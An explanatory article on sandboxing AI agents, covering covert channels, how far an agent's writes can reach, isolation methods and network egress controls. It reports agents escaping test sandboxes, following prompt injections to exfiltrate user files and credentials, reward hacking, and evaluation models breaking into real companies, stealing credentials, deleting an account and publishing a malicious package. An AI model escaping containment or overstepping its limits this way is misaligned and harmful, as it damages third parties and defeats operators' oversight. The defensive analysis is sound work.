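# Sandboxing AI agents that can write state but cannot reach production systems

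## What a sandbox is meant to guarantee

A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses the code inside it can access. Programmers have long used sandboxes to run software they do not fully trust, and companies now use them for AI agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that its outputs become actions such as commands, file edits or web requests. Most work requires an agent to write something, so operators usually let it write files, fill caches, install packages and perhaps fetch web pages, but not touch production systems, which are the live systems that users or a business depend on.

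In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their isolated environments and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites such incidents as a reason to redesign the environments that agents run in.

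### One agent at work

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in how a program prints dates. The model produces only text, so it cannot open a file by itself. A harness, which is ordinary software, passes messages to the model and carries out its tool calls. A tool call is a structured request in the model's output that names a tool and what to do with it, such as "run this command".

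Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The harness puts the developer's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. If the model returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a final answer, which is a message with no tool call. Reaching that point may take hundreds of tool calls.

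To fix the date bug, the agent might read the source file, edit two lines and run the project's tests. The tests fail because a library is missing, so the next tool call installs it from a package repository, a server that hosts published software for download. The tests then pass, and the agent reports that it has fixed the bug. A run is one such attempt at a task, from start to shutdown.

The closing message is only a small part of what the run produced. Bolin points out that a software agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the machine. The run also left test logs, a copy of the library in a cache, and a line in the repository's records showing who fetched what. All of this is state, meaning anything an agent can change that persists long enough for someone or something else to read it.

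Nobody can approve an agent's commands in advance, because the model generates them as it goes, so the sandbox's limits have to apply to whatever runs. *Sandlock* (2026), a design for confining agent code on Linux, starts from this problem. It notes that a single task may launch installers, test suites and snippets of new code dozens of times a minute, and that the agent has legitimate reasons to contact model providers, package repositories and documentation sites.

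A sandbox's limits have to apply to every route by which the agent acts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) makes this a condition for sandboxing to work, because a single helper tool outside the sandbox or a single unfiltered channel leaves the protection incomplete. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox covers the command-line tool that ships with Codex, but tools that a user connects from other servers have to enforce their own limits.

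### Three promises that come apart

People who call an agent sandboxed may have any of these promises in mind:

- The agent cannot read secrets, such as passwords, keys or customer records.
- The agent cannot change live systems.
- The agent cannot send information out.

Computer security has separate words for the first two. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) relates confidentiality to the disclosure of information and integrity to its modification. In a payroll system, confidentiality means an employee can't find out the boss's salary, and integrity means the employee can't change their own.

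Confidentiality also requires limits on what an agent can send out, because the agent may have legitimate access to information it must not disclose. A coding agent, for example, has to read the proprietary code it is fixing, so the sandbox can only keep that code from leaking by restricting what the agent sends.

A sandbox can meet one of these guarantees and fail another. If an agent has no network connection but its operator has left a file of passwords in the working folder, it can read secrets but has no obvious way to send them anywhere. An agent with no secrets in view and no route to the internet can still damage a company's live product if it can write to a folder from which that product is built. Purdue University's *Access Control* lecture notes give the general reason: a program cannot leak a secret without reading it, but it can introduce bad data without reading any.

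Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in which the sandbox "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." It involved Claude Cowork, a product in which Anthropic's model works on files that a user has chosen to share. The code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) allows requests only to approved destinations. One of these was Anthropic's own service, which the product needs in order to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the shared folder could carry hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked the request's destination but not whose account the request would use.

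That verdict is right about the virtual machine, which kept the agent away from the rest of the user's computer. But it overrates the arrangement as a whole, since the user presumably cared at least as much about where the shared files went. To fix this, Anthropic added a second check that passes only requests carrying the session's own credential.

These guarantees are separate goals, but the mechanisms that enforce them depend on each other. Anthropic argues in its account of sandboxing for Claude Code, its coding agent, that limits on files and limits on the network each fail without the other. A compromised agent could send out keys it finds on disk if the network is open, and it could escape the sandbox by tampering with files, and so gain network access, if the file system is open.

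### The confinement problem

The problem of stopping a program from sending information out is much older than AI agents. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, a "service", on private data and wants to make sure that it passes the data to nobody else, including the service's owner. Lampson took it as known how to stop the service from reading or altering what it should not. Leaks remained a problem, and a worse one, because customers can see wrong answers but usually won't notice that their data has leaked.

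An agent's operator is in roughly the customer's position, except that the party at the other end may be an attacker, another agent, or a later run of the same agent rather than an owner.

Lampson listed ways the service could leak the data. It might keep the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file that the owner can open, or send the data in a message. It might also encode the data in its bill, in whether a file is locked, or in how heavily it loads the machine, which another program can detect as a slowdown.

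A confined program would be safe if it called no other program. Lampson called this restriction total isolation and dismissed it as impractical, because a program calls on the operating system even to read a file or get memory. He replaced it with a rule of transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. Under this rule, the package repository must either be trustworthy or be confined with the coding agent. To make the repository trustworthy, someone has to list every channel through which it could pass information along and block each one. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find all such channels in a system of even moderate complexity.

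Later writers sorted the channels into two kinds. In a storage channel, one party alters something that another party reads, such as a file, a file's name or the amount of free disk space. In a timing channel, the information lies in when something happens rather than what happens, as Shmatikov puts it in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. Lampson's own categories were different, which causes confusion. He distinguished storage channels, legitimate channels (such as the bill) and covert channels, and reserved "covert" for effects like system load that nobody intended for information transfer. By the time Millen wrote *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, specialists called both storage and timing channels covert. In that broader sense, a covert channel is any path that carries information although it was not designed for communication. Millen adds that the line between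 storage and timing never became quite clear. One well-known channel, based on the movement of a disk's reading arm, has features of both.

The distinction still matters because closing some channels reduces performance more than closing others. According to a Purdue University summary, Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the rest seemed to require an unreasonable sacrifice of performance. Even slow channels can leak important secrets. Millen uses the example of a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in under nine minutes at one bit per second.

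Storage channels look like the more immediate worry for an agent with permission to write. They require only a place where one party can write and another can read, with no delicate measurement, and the operator has already given the agent write access.

Closing every channel completely would mean leaving the agent no choice that an outsider can observe. In standard information theory, a message of k bits can distinguish 2^k possibilities, so if an outsider can tell which of N permitted actions the agent took, the choice carries up to log2 N bits, which is zero only when N is one. For example, if the agent may install any one of eight approved packages and an outsider can see which, the choice carries up to log2 8 = 3 bits.

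Lampson had reached the same conclusion by different reasoning. His principle of masking requires the caller, not the confined program, to determine everything that enters a legitimate or covert channel. He granted that enforcing this might take substantial resources, so he suggested that customers who could accept some leakage limit how much information a channel can carry instead. For example, restricting the format of bills would reduce the leak through them to between a few bits and a few tens of bits. An operator whose agent makes visible choices can likewise promise to limit how much information leaks, but not to prevent leaks entirely.

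### Rules for secrecy and for integrity

Two formal models from the 1970s define what a program must not do, to protect secrets from disclosure and important data from corruption. Both assign a level to every program and file.

The secrecy model comes from *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973). Under this model, a program may not read anything above its own level or write anything below it. A program running at the Secret level can therefore read an Unclassified file but cannot write to it, because it might copy secrets into the file.

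Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model reverses the read and write rules used to protect confidentiality. A program may not read data of lower integrity than its own level or write to data of higher integrity. Unreliable data therefore has no permitted route into things that others depend on.

A coding agent that reads public web pages and installs public packages belongs near the bottom of Biba's integrity scale, so the model forbids it to write anything that a production system relies on. The Bell-LaPadula rules, which protect secrecy, do not forbid this. Sandhu finds it odd that they let an Unclassified program write to a Secret file, and so possibly damage it. An operator who carefully follows the secrecy rules may therefore do nothing to protect integrity.

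Enforcing both models with a single set of levels does not work well either. Together, their rules let a program read and write only at its own level, so nothing flows between levels, which is close to the total isolation that Lampson had rejected. Sandhu explains that the usual remedy is to give each program and file two separate labels, one for secrecy and one for integrity.

Neither model deals with covert channels, as Millen learned early in his career. He had just proved mathematically that an experimental operating-system kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model. Its designer then explained to a meeting that a high-level program could signal to a lower-level one by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct, but it covered only reading and writing files, not changes to the remaining quota.

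### Reach

An agent's reach is everything it can affect, either directly or through other systems that act on what it wrote. Network diagrams usually show which machines can connect to each other, which is not the right way to judge the reach of an agent that can write state, because other systems act on what it wrote with their own permissions.

An agent's reach is what mathematicians call a closure, a set built by applying the same rule until nothing new appears. The starting set, R₀, is everything the agent can write. R₁ is R₀ plus every system that acts on something in R₀ and everything those systems can change. The same rule applied to R₁ gives R₂, and so on. The agent's reach is the first set to which the rule adds nothing. If the number of systems is finite, the process always stops.

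In a hypothetical small company, an agent works in a sandbox where it can write to its own folder and to a package cache, a local store of software that saves people from downloading the same package twice. A build server, which turns source code into the finished product, installs packages from the same cache. It also holds a password for the live database, because each release may need to change the layout of the tables. A firewall blocks all traffic between the sandbox and the database.

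| Round | What joins the reach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Sandbox folder, package cache | The agent can write to both |
| 1 | Build server, live database | The build server runs packages from the cache and can change the database |
| 2 | Nothing | No further system acts on any of these |

The firewall works and passes every test. The sandbox has no direct link to the database, but there is a path through the cache and the build server. The first link in that path, from the sandbox to the cache, is realistic. In the evaluation environment behind the July 2026 incident, the only network access OpenAI intended was package installation through an internally hosted proxy and cache.

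"Acts on" covers more than running code. A system that parses a file acts on it, and so does another agent that reads text and may follow it. Anthropic discovered this by accident when staff posted a working malicious prompt in the company's chat system to discuss it after an internal security exercise. Someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read that chat. Whoever wrote the prompt could have influenced those agents through a channel that everyone thought of as conversation between people.

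Reach describes the worst case. The database can be in the set even if no agent could alter it, because an agent would still need to produce a package that the build server accepts and that uses the password. Sandhu justifies assuming the worst in access control generally on the grounds that a designer who doesn't know what a program does has to treat every possible flow of information as an actual one.

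The definition also shows which links the company could cut. It could make the cache read-only for the agent, give the sandbox its own cache, or remove the database password from the build server. It could also put a check between the cache and the build server. This check would be a release step, the point at which a system outside the sandbox accepts something written inside it. Sandhu describes the equivalent in secrecy systems, where information may pass from a high level to a low one only through a process that sanitizes it. A release step shortens the reach only if it can stop what it inspects, so a reviewer who approves everything leaves the closure unchanged.

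### How an agent comes to be compromised

An agent is compromised when it acts against its operator's intent. This can happen because it follows injected instructions, makes a mistake, or pursues its assigned task in a way nobody intended.

Injected instructions, usually called prompt injection, are commands hidden in material the agent reads, such as a web page, a file or a tool's output. The model takes in everything as text and may follow the planted commands as if the operator had given them. The commands can also arrive through the user. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine setup work but also told Claude to send out a file of cloud credentials. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic observes that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same, and that only limits on the network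 and on readable files could have helped.

An agent can cause damage by mistake, without any adversary. It might misread a situation and delete the wrong folder, or run a test against the live database because the configuration file pointed there.

Pursuing a task by unintended means is the least familiar of the three. OpenAI uses the term reward hacking for agents that complete tasks in unintended ways to get a higher reward or to get it more easily. The simple cases are shortcuts, such as finding the answers on a public website. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. These cases involved no attacker, and the agent was not confused about its task.

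Isolation should hold in all three cases, which is its main advantage over training a model to behave well or screening its actions. Those measures change how often an agent tries something harmful. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6% of the time when they could adapt over 100 attempts. A password that was never in the sandbox cannot leak from it, no matter how many attempts are made or why the agent looks for it.

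The three cases test a boundary to different degrees. A mistaken agent runs into it at random, and an injected agent tries what its attacker thought of. An agent stuck on a task may keep searching for a way through until the run ends. Anthropic finds that more capable models make fewer errors but are better at getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. A boundary with an obscure gap may therefore hold against mistakes for years but fail within hours against an agent that is searching for a way through.

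## Separating the agent's code from its host

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls the disk, the memory and the network. A program uses these by making system calls, which are requests that the kernel can carry out or refuse. Ways of isolating code differ mainly in which software receives the agent's system calls, and in how much of that software an attacker would have to defeat to take over the host, the machine on which the sandbox runs.

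The coding agent fixing the date bug makes one such call to write the edited source file to disk. It then makes another to create a new process (a running program) for the tests.

AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation* defines the trusted computing base as all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a sandbox to enforce its policy. A flaw in any one of them may defeat the sandbox, so designers try to keep the trusted computing base small.

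### Five ways to isolate code

Process restrictions are the lightest kind of isolation. The agent's command runs as an ordinary process on the developer's machine, and the kernel refuses requests that break a set of rules. On Linux, the Landlock feature limits a process to certain folders, and seccomp blocks whole types of system call. Seccomp can't look up the file name a call refers to, so it can't enforce rules about folders by itself. When the agent saves the date file, the host kernel checks that the file is in a writable folder and then changes the real file on the developer's disk. When the agent starts the tests, the host kernel creates the process and applies the same limits to it.

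To escape, an attacker would need a flaw in the host kernel or a gap in the rules. One such gap is that a process can keep using files it opened before the rules took effect. *Sandlock*, which builds on Landlock and seccomp, treats the host kernel as trusted and kernel flaws as out of scope. It recommends a microVM instead when customers who might attack one another share a machine.

A container also consists of ordinary processes on the host kernel, but they have their own view of the files, the network and other running processes. Docker is the best-known tool for running containers. Both of the agent's calls still go straight to the host kernel, which checks whether they are allowed. The edited file normally goes into the container's private layer, unless the operator has mounted the real project folder, making it available inside the container.

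*Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug affects all of them. Code can also escape a container without a kernel bug. AI Engineer describes a 2024 security advisory for runc, a program that starts containers. Errors during setup could leave a process inside the container able to access the host's files. An operator can also expose the host by letting the container talk to the Docker service, which can mount the host's entire disk in a new container.

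Blocking more system calls exposes less of the kernel, but it also breaks programs that need those calls. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu Linux needs 224. A coding agent installs whatever its task requires, so its operator can't easily settle on a short list of calls to allow.

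gVisor, which Google developed, places a substitute kernel between the agent and the host. This component, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that implements much of Linux's interface itself. gVisor's *Platform Guide* explains how the Sentry gets the agent's calls: in the Systrap version, the host kernel interrupts the agent's program at each call and hands control to gVisor. The Sentry then creates the test process by itself. Saving the file does involve the host kernel, because the real disk is there, but gVisor issues a request of its own and never forwards the agent's. A second component, the Gofer, controls which files are accessible. An attacker would typically have to break the Sentry first, and then find a flaw in the host that the Sentry's limited set of calls can trigger.

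A microVM goes further and gives the agent its own complete Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. Amazon built Firecracker, a program that runs microVMs, for its cloud services. The guest kernel creates the test process without involving the host. To save the file, it writes blocks of data to a virtual disk, and Firecracker passes them to the host kernel for storage. Agache and colleagues chose this design over sharing folders with the host because file systems are large and complex, and handling only blocks keeps much of the host's file system code out of the agent's reach.

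The guest kernel alone decides whether the agent may write to a particular file, and Firecracker's design assumes that this kernel may be hostile. An agent that takes over the guest kernel can rewrite the whole virtual disk, but to reach the host it must still get past Firecracker or KVM, the part of the host kernel that runs virtual machines. An attacker who took over the Firecracker process would still be confined by another sandbox, the jailer, which permits only 24 system calls and 30 device-control requests.

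Full virtual machines work in the same way, but the program that runs them emulates a general-purpose computer. QEMU, a common choice, has more than 1.4 million lines of code and over 40 virtual devices, including sound and USB. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines and a handful of devices. Both also rely on KVM, which adds another 120,000 lines. A full virtual machine can run Windows and other software that Firecracker can't. Both provide a separate kernel, but the microVM has the smaller trusted computing base, so the full virtual machine's security boundary is not stronger.

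Before Firecracker, Amazon's Lambda service used containers only to separate programs belonging to the same customer, and put different customers in different virtual machines. This suggests that its engineers trusted containers less than virtual machines to keep customers apart.

Virtual machines that share a processor can still leak information through its timing and caches, covert channels of the kind Lampson described. Agache and colleagues consider several countermeasures necessary in a public cloud, including turning off the feature that lets two programs share a processor core.

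### What isolation costs

Start-up time matters for agents because they run many short commands. The table gives published figures, including some that Cohen and Fogel collected for the security company Pillar in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* (2026). Bubblewrap is a Linux tool that gives a process a restricted view of files and the network.

| Isolation | Start-up time | Source |
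|---|---|---|
| Landlock and seccomp | About 6 ms | *Sandlock*, 2026 |
| Bubblewrap | About 30 ms | *Sandlock*, 2026 |
| Docker container | About 300 ms | *Sandlock*, 2026 |
| Hosted container (Daytona) | About 90 ms | Cohen and Fogel, 2026 |
| gVisor | About 200 ms | *Sandlock*, 2026 |
| Firecracker | Under 125 ms | Agache and colleagues, 2020 |
| Hosted Firecracker (E2B) | About 150 ms | Cohen and Fogel, 2026 |
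| Typical full virtual machine | Seconds | Agache and colleagues, 2020 |

These figures come from different machines and methods, so small differences mean little. They do show that a microVM can start about as fast as a container, so a stronger boundary doesn't have to mean a slower start, as was once assumed. Agache and colleagues also found that memory overhead was small, at under 5 MB per microVM, or about 4% of the smallest Lambda program's 128 MB.

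Operators can hide the remaining delay by keeping some microVMs ready. The average number needed is the rate of new requests multiplied by the time each microVM takes to start. At 80 requests per second and 0.125 seconds per start, that is 10 microVMs.

For agents, though, the boundary may cause little of the startup delay. *Readie* (2026) analyses 6,833 agent sessions and traces slow starts largely to loading software. Downloading packages on demand is slow, and so is loading one large image (a ready-made set of files) with everything anyone might need. Saved copies of earlier sandboxes often don't fit a new run, because an agent chooses its next package only after seeing the last step's result.

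Once the sandbox is running, the slowdown depends on what the agent does. In the *Sandlock* benchmark, a database under process restrictions handled about as many requests per second as one with no sandbox, while one in Docker handled about 76% as many. gVisor slows every system call. *Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant* (2021) reports that interception took about 800 nanoseconds, compared with 70 for an ordinary Linux call. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, ordinary memory use is not slowed once the program has access to the memory.

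Older gVisor measurements probably overstate the slowdown. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) describes a faster way of intercepting system calls than gVisor's previous general-purpose method. In *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* (Junior, 2026), a user could not match the official storage results, and Zach Koopmans replied that the guide was about six years old and predated Systrap.

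More recently, *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment of agents, found that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20 to 40% slower. A reply from the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so users would hardly notice the slowdown. Abdollahi and colleagues found that their Airlock sandbox lengthened an agent's average local tool call from 1.04 to 1.28 seconds, or 23%. Network-heavy tasks were 39% slower, but disk-heavy tasks were no slower. Model calls took over 70% of the total time, so a 23% slowdown in everything else would lengthen a task by at most about 7% (0.23 × 0.3).

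The more serious drawback may be that ordinary tools stop working. *SideKernel* (2026) compares five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on Macs, using 23 tests of what a user can do inside them. SideKernel itself and Docker Sandboxes passed 19, and the other three passed 12. SideKernel's developers designed the comparison, but their own product still failed four tests. These failures matter for security because they give users a reason to run some commands outside the sandbox.

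### What coding agents ship with

Codex runs in a sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the Codex documentation as of June 2026, Codex on a developer's own computer can write only to the current workspace, which includes temporary folders, and its commands have no network access. Some folders within the workspace stay read-only, including those that hold the project's version history and Codex's own settings. Codex has to ask the user before it edits files outside the workspace or runs a command that needs the network.

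Codex's sandbox uses Seatbelt, Apple's built-in system for restricting processes, on a Mac, and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux. The cloud version of Codex runs in containers that OpenAI manages. Users can turn the sandbox off through a setting whose name begins with "danger", but OpenAI disallows that setting in its own internal configuration.

Claude Code also uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap, but the user has to turn the sandbox on. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation as of May 2026, commands can then write only to the working folder and its subfolders and connect only to approved internet domains. They can still read nearly the whole computer, apart from certain blocked folders. Cohen and Fogel list Claude Code as reading only the working folder. If the documentation is correct, that listing is wrong, and commands could read keys that a user keeps elsewhere on the disk.

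If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed by default. Administrators can make this an error instead. When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may propose running it outside the sandbox, which normally requires the user's permission. Anthropic's documentation suggests running Docker outside the sandbox because it doesn't work inside.

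The sandbox covers only part of the agent. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* (November 2026) says the sandbox restricts shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's file-editing tools follow separate permission rules, and connected tool servers run directly on the host without these limits. Anthropic therefore considers this sandbox insufficient for unattended work and recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate program that applies the same restrictions to everything.

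Both companies present sandboxing partly as a way to interrupt users less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, reports 84% fewer permission prompts in internal use. Anthropic argues that this also helps security, because people who have to approve everything stop reading what they approve. That seems plausible, but the figure doesn't measure how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped.

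### How well models escape containers

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford built SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of 18 tasks, to measure whether models can break out of containers (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*). Each task puts a model in a container with a deliberate weakness, and puts that container inside a virtual machine so that a successful escape does no harm. The model is told to escape, but not what the weakness is. It succeeds if it retrieves a secret text from a file outside the container.

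Four tasks concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight the software that runs each container, and six the kernel. Every model had five attempts at each task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeding in 18% of attempts and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. No model solved any task in the two hardest of the five difficulty levels.

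That changed within about two months of publication, when Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. Marchand and colleagues had raised the limit to 100 million tokens for the newer models, so some of the improvement may come from the extra tokens. Even so, the public tasks are now too easy to tell the strongest models apart. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, which the researchers attribute to the model's attempts to break out.

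Every task uses a known type of weakness with a known method of attack. Some are configuration mistakes, such as giving a container too many privileges, and others are old software flaws that an operator could have patched. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often a model could escape from an up-to-date, carefully configured container, or whether it could discover a new flaw. It also doesn't cover escapes from virtual machines, and nobody monitored for attacks as a security team might.

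The models found four escape routes that the researchers had not intended. Two relied on default login details that the researchers had left in the virtual machine. The researchers were building a test of container security and still made the kind of mistake it tests for, which suggests that ordinary operators will make such mistakes too.

Other evidence also suggests that misconfiguration is the more common problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a review of recent internal tests that found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of Anthropic's own sandbox tooling. The review did find several cases in which models used configuration mistakes, though none compromised outside systems. Previously unknown vulnerabilities are also a risk. Anthropic notes that OpenAI's models used one to escape a sealed sandbox in the July 2026 incident.

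Marchand and colleagues conclude that developers should treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a tightly restricted container inside it. Anthropic has since moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation, and OpenAI moved to microVMs after July.

### What a stronger boundary leaves open

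Running every agent in a microVM does not by itself keep agents from reaching production systems. If the small company from the earlier example did this, its agent could still write to the package cache, and the build server would still install packages from that cache, so the agent could still reach the live database.

Separating the agent's code from its host makes the agent less likely to extend its reach by taking over the host. How much this helps depends on the other risks. Let p be the chance that the agent escapes and does damage, and q the chance that it does damage through services it is allowed to use. If the two are independent, the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). With made-up values of 10% for p and 5% for q, the total is 14.5%. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers the total to about 5.1%, and even a perfect boundary could only lower it to 5%.

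The value of p matters most where a host has other things worth attacking. A cloud provider may run thousands of customers' sandboxes on one machine, so a single escape could expose them all. On a machine that holds nothing but one agent, an escape might give the attacker little beyond what the agent already had.

Isolating an agent's code from its host does not protect what the operator places inside the sandbox. Cohen and Fogel argue that a microVM containing keys to a company's cloud account is hardly safer than a container with the same keys. This holds for theft of the keys, since an agent that can read them doesn't need to escape to steal them. Anthropic warns in its November 2026 documentation that no kind of isolation protects code in a project folder the agent can write to. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends virtual machines for agents' code and tells developers to restrict the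 network and protect credentials separately.

The coding agent may also send a request to store a new package in the shared cache. With process restrictions or a container, the host kernel sends the request. In gVisor, the Sentry handles it first, and in a microVM it passes through the guest kernel and Firecracker's virtual network card. Even if all of these components work correctly, the package will still reach the cache because the operator has allowed the connection. AI Engineer notes that Firecracker's guidance for operators leaves network traffic filtering to the host. To stop the package, the operator needs a rule in the cache or a filter on the network between the agent and the cache.

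## Cutting off the network, and cases where it was left open

Egress is network traffic that leaves the sandbox. Operators usually control it by blocking all of it and then allowing only what the task needs, an approach called default-deny. If they start with an open network instead, they have to anticipate every dangerous destination. Default-deny also makes mistakes easier to notice. If the operator forgets a destination the agent needs, a tool stops working and someone reports it, whereas a gap in a blocklist can go unnoticed until an agent uses it. Anthropic made default-deny the rule on its computing clusters during a security effort that began in April 2026.

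The list of exceptions is called an allowlist, and it can be short for the coding agent that fixes the date bug. How much it protects depends on what the software enforcing it can check.

### What each filter can check

A firewall compares the IP address of each connection with the list. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* mentions a container template from Anthropic that restricts Claude Code in this way. An address only roughly identifies the site at the other end, because large hosting companies serve many unrelated sites from the same address. Sites also change their addresses, so the list goes out of date.

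A proxy can check hostnames instead. Claude Code's built-in proxy compares each hostname a program requests with the allowlist, and prompts the user about new ones. Anthropic notes that the proxy does not decrypt traffic. It can therefore identify the requested site, but not the page, the account or the data uploaded. It also relies on the hostname that the agent's program supplies, and can't confirm that the encrypted request is meant for that site.

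A stricter proxy decrypts each request, inspects it and re-encrypts it before sending it on. The operator can then allow downloads but block uploads, or limit a site to one account. Checking whose credential a request carries, as Anthropic began doing after the Cowork leak, also requires decryption. But every program in the sandbox has to accept the proxy's certificate in place of the website's, and some don't. The proxy also handles passwords in readable form, which makes it worth attacking. And it may still let through data that the agent has disguised as an ordinary request.

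Name lookups are an easily overlooked way for information to leave a sandbox. Before a program connects to a site, it normally asks a server called a resolver to turn the site's name into an address. The resolver may pass the request to a server run by whoever owns that name, so the lookup can carry information out even if the firewall then blocks the connection. Willison's *httpjail* describes an experimental tool that filters coding agents' web requests. By default, the tool allows all name lookups but blocks other non-web traffic. A tighter design gives the sandbox no resolver and has the proxy look up a name only after finding it on the allowlist.

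Few operators can do without a network exception for installing packages. Many replace the public registry with an internal mirror, a server that keeps copies of published packages. The sandbox connects only to the mirror, which can log each package's name and version and block unapproved ones. These checks don't show what a package will do once installed, unless someone has examined its code. The mirror also often has an internet connection that the sandbox lacks, because it has to fetch the packages. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents made an internal package repository a main target before they got into Hugging Face.

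Even with all these filters, Anthropic warns, any setup that allows egress can still leak data the agent can read.

### Why the rules belong outside the sandbox

An agent that can run commands can change anything its user account can change. Many programs read their proxy settings from environment variables, and an agent can delete those variables or run a program that ignores them. It could also add a destination to an allowlist stored in the project folder.

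The operator has to remove every network route except the permitted one and keep the network rules somewhere the agent can't write. Anthropic says that Claude Code's sandbox can reach the internet only through a local connection to a proxy running outside the sandbox.

API keys, the passwords that programs use to access a service, should also stay outside the agent's environment. Anthropic suggests that a proxy outside the environment add the key to each request, so the agent can use the service without seeing the key.

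Lampson's rule of transitivity applies to networks, so the operator also has to cut off every machine that the agent may use, such as a test server with its own internet connection.

### A prompt that says the network is closed

Operators often describe the environment in the prompt, with a sentence such as "You do not have internet access." The sentence doesn't block any connections, but it saves the agent some fruitless attempts when the network is closed. If the network is open, the sentence is false, and believing it gives the agent a reason to treat any website it reaches as fake.

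On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its own tests for similar behaviour by Claude. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each with a different model and a different victim.

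All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, built the environments. In its prompt, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Claude did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the companies, and neither company knew.

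The models ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses to prevent misuse of its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. That left the network configuration as almost the only safeguard.

Four of the six runs used Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional target in these runs shared a name with a real company's website. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the simulated target without finding the flag, then searched more widely and found the real company. Over the four runs, it extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In at least one run, it also deleted a user's account. The model recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued. It also found user accounts whose names referred to capture-the-flag exercises, which Anthropic suspects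 other AI agents had left.

During one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 harmed a company that was not part of the exercise. It had found instructions telling a fictional company's employees to install a Python package that did not exist. It planned to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the target to install it. Registering a PyPI account took most of the run. The model needed an email address, which required a phone number, which it had to pay for. It found no money, but eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted.

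The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems installed and ran it, so Mythos 5 could reach all of them through PyPI. Anthropic later said it believed that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. One firm's scanner was apparently a sandbox too, but it contained credentials and had a way to send them out. It leaked them, and the model used them to get into that firm's live database.

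The third model was an unreleased internal research model at Anthropic. Its assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model scanned roughly 9,000 addresses looking for it elsewhere. It broke into one company's application using well-known techniques. It then noticed that the system was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that it was real and stopped.

The agents got out in different ways. In the Opus 4.7 runs, the agent's own container had a direct connection to the internet. Mythos 5 used credentials it found inside the exercise, and the research model routed its traffic through the machines it was supposed to attack. A firewall around the agent's own container might have stopped Opus 4.7, but not the research model, unless the same rule had applied to the target machines.

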